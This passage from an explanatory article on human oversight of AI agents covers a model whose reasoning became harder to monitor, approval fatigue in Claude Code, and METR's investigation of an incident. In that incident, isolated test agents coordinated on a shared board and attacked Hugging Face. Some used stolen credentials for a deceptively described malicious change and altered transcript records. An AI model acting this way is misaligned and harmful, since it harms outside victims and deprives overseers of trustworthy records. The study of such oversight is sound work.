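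It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond these problems. Participants were right 38% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% about Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy differed this much between two models on the same kind of math, so results could be quite different with agents' transcripts.

Written reasoning can also become less useful to monitors. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI adds that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A model may misbehave less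 often and still leave fewer signs when it does. OpenAI's statement concerns its own monitors and doesn't show how well a person would do with the same text.

### Clicking "approve"

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of the prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that the newsletter Resilient Cyber reported. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. In auto mode, a classifier reviews commands so that the user doesn't have to.

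A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 10 actions in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all actions, and a reviewer who catches 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones approves 94%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of actions at random approves 97% and stops almost none of the harmful ones. To tell these reviewers apart, a developer has to know what they do when an action is harmful.

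The software company Hyrax summarizes a comparison in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, although people who approve quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the share of dangerous commands blocked isn't enough to judge a classifier, since one that blocked every command would score 100%. Still, the testers let through more than eight in ten dangerous commands, which is a poor result even if the classifier is flawed.

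Users rejected plans much more often, at a rate of 39%. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual commands without thinking. That may be right, but plans also contain more to disagree with, and a user might reject a safe one because it uses the wrong software library. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and others in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. The 39% rejection rate therefore suggests that people engage with plans, but it can't show that they catch the dangerous ones.

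Many people stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. An Anthropic study published in February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News reports that the share was over 40% after 750 sessions, and that users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users may be watching the agent instead of approving each step. However, people who reach 750 sessions probably differed from other users to begin with, and someone who has turned off the approval prompts can only stop the agent by interrupting it.

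Asking for approval less often could make the remaining prompts more useful. One way to do this is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where commands can't damage anything outside it, though Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring. If 900 of the 990 harmless actions no longer needed approval, the same reviewer would raise about 11 or 12 alarms instead of 57, and seven of them would be real. This works only if all ten harmful actions still need approval.

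### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

A human reviewer can look at one command, but a large incident may produce far more text than anyone could read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes such a case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

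Two staff members from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their material included files and about 63,000 messages. Reading the messages alone, at ten seconds each, would have taken 175 hours, roughly the total working time of three people over six ten-hour days. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, which takes 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute.

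They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents sorted the messages into categories, searched the transcripts and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to inspect. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

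OpenAI used searches to select the transcripts before anyone read them. It first searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied about 285 transcripts. This set is useful for reconstructing the attack, but readers can't tell from it how many agents stayed out. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the name of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

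The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents (30%) had received work that originated with one coordinating agent. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 49%.

People and models both misread the material. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. One analysis agent omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

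One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarized this episode made a subtler mistake by not making clear that the proposal was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it replied that the first might have *overstated* how worrying it was. Someone who read only the two summaries would have thought the episode far less serious than it was. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis, though they noticed no case of this.

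The investigators found small alterations that agents had made to the record in about 7% of the transcripts. These were obvious, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. They thought it unlikely that agents had deleted messages from the board, but couldn't rule that out either. They also didn't know why many of the agents had stopped at the same moment on July 12.

METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents. In a similar case, people could read a random sample of the passages that the models passed over. If they read 300 and found nothing important, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unread passages were important. In a record with a million passages, that could still leave about 10,000 important passages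 unread.
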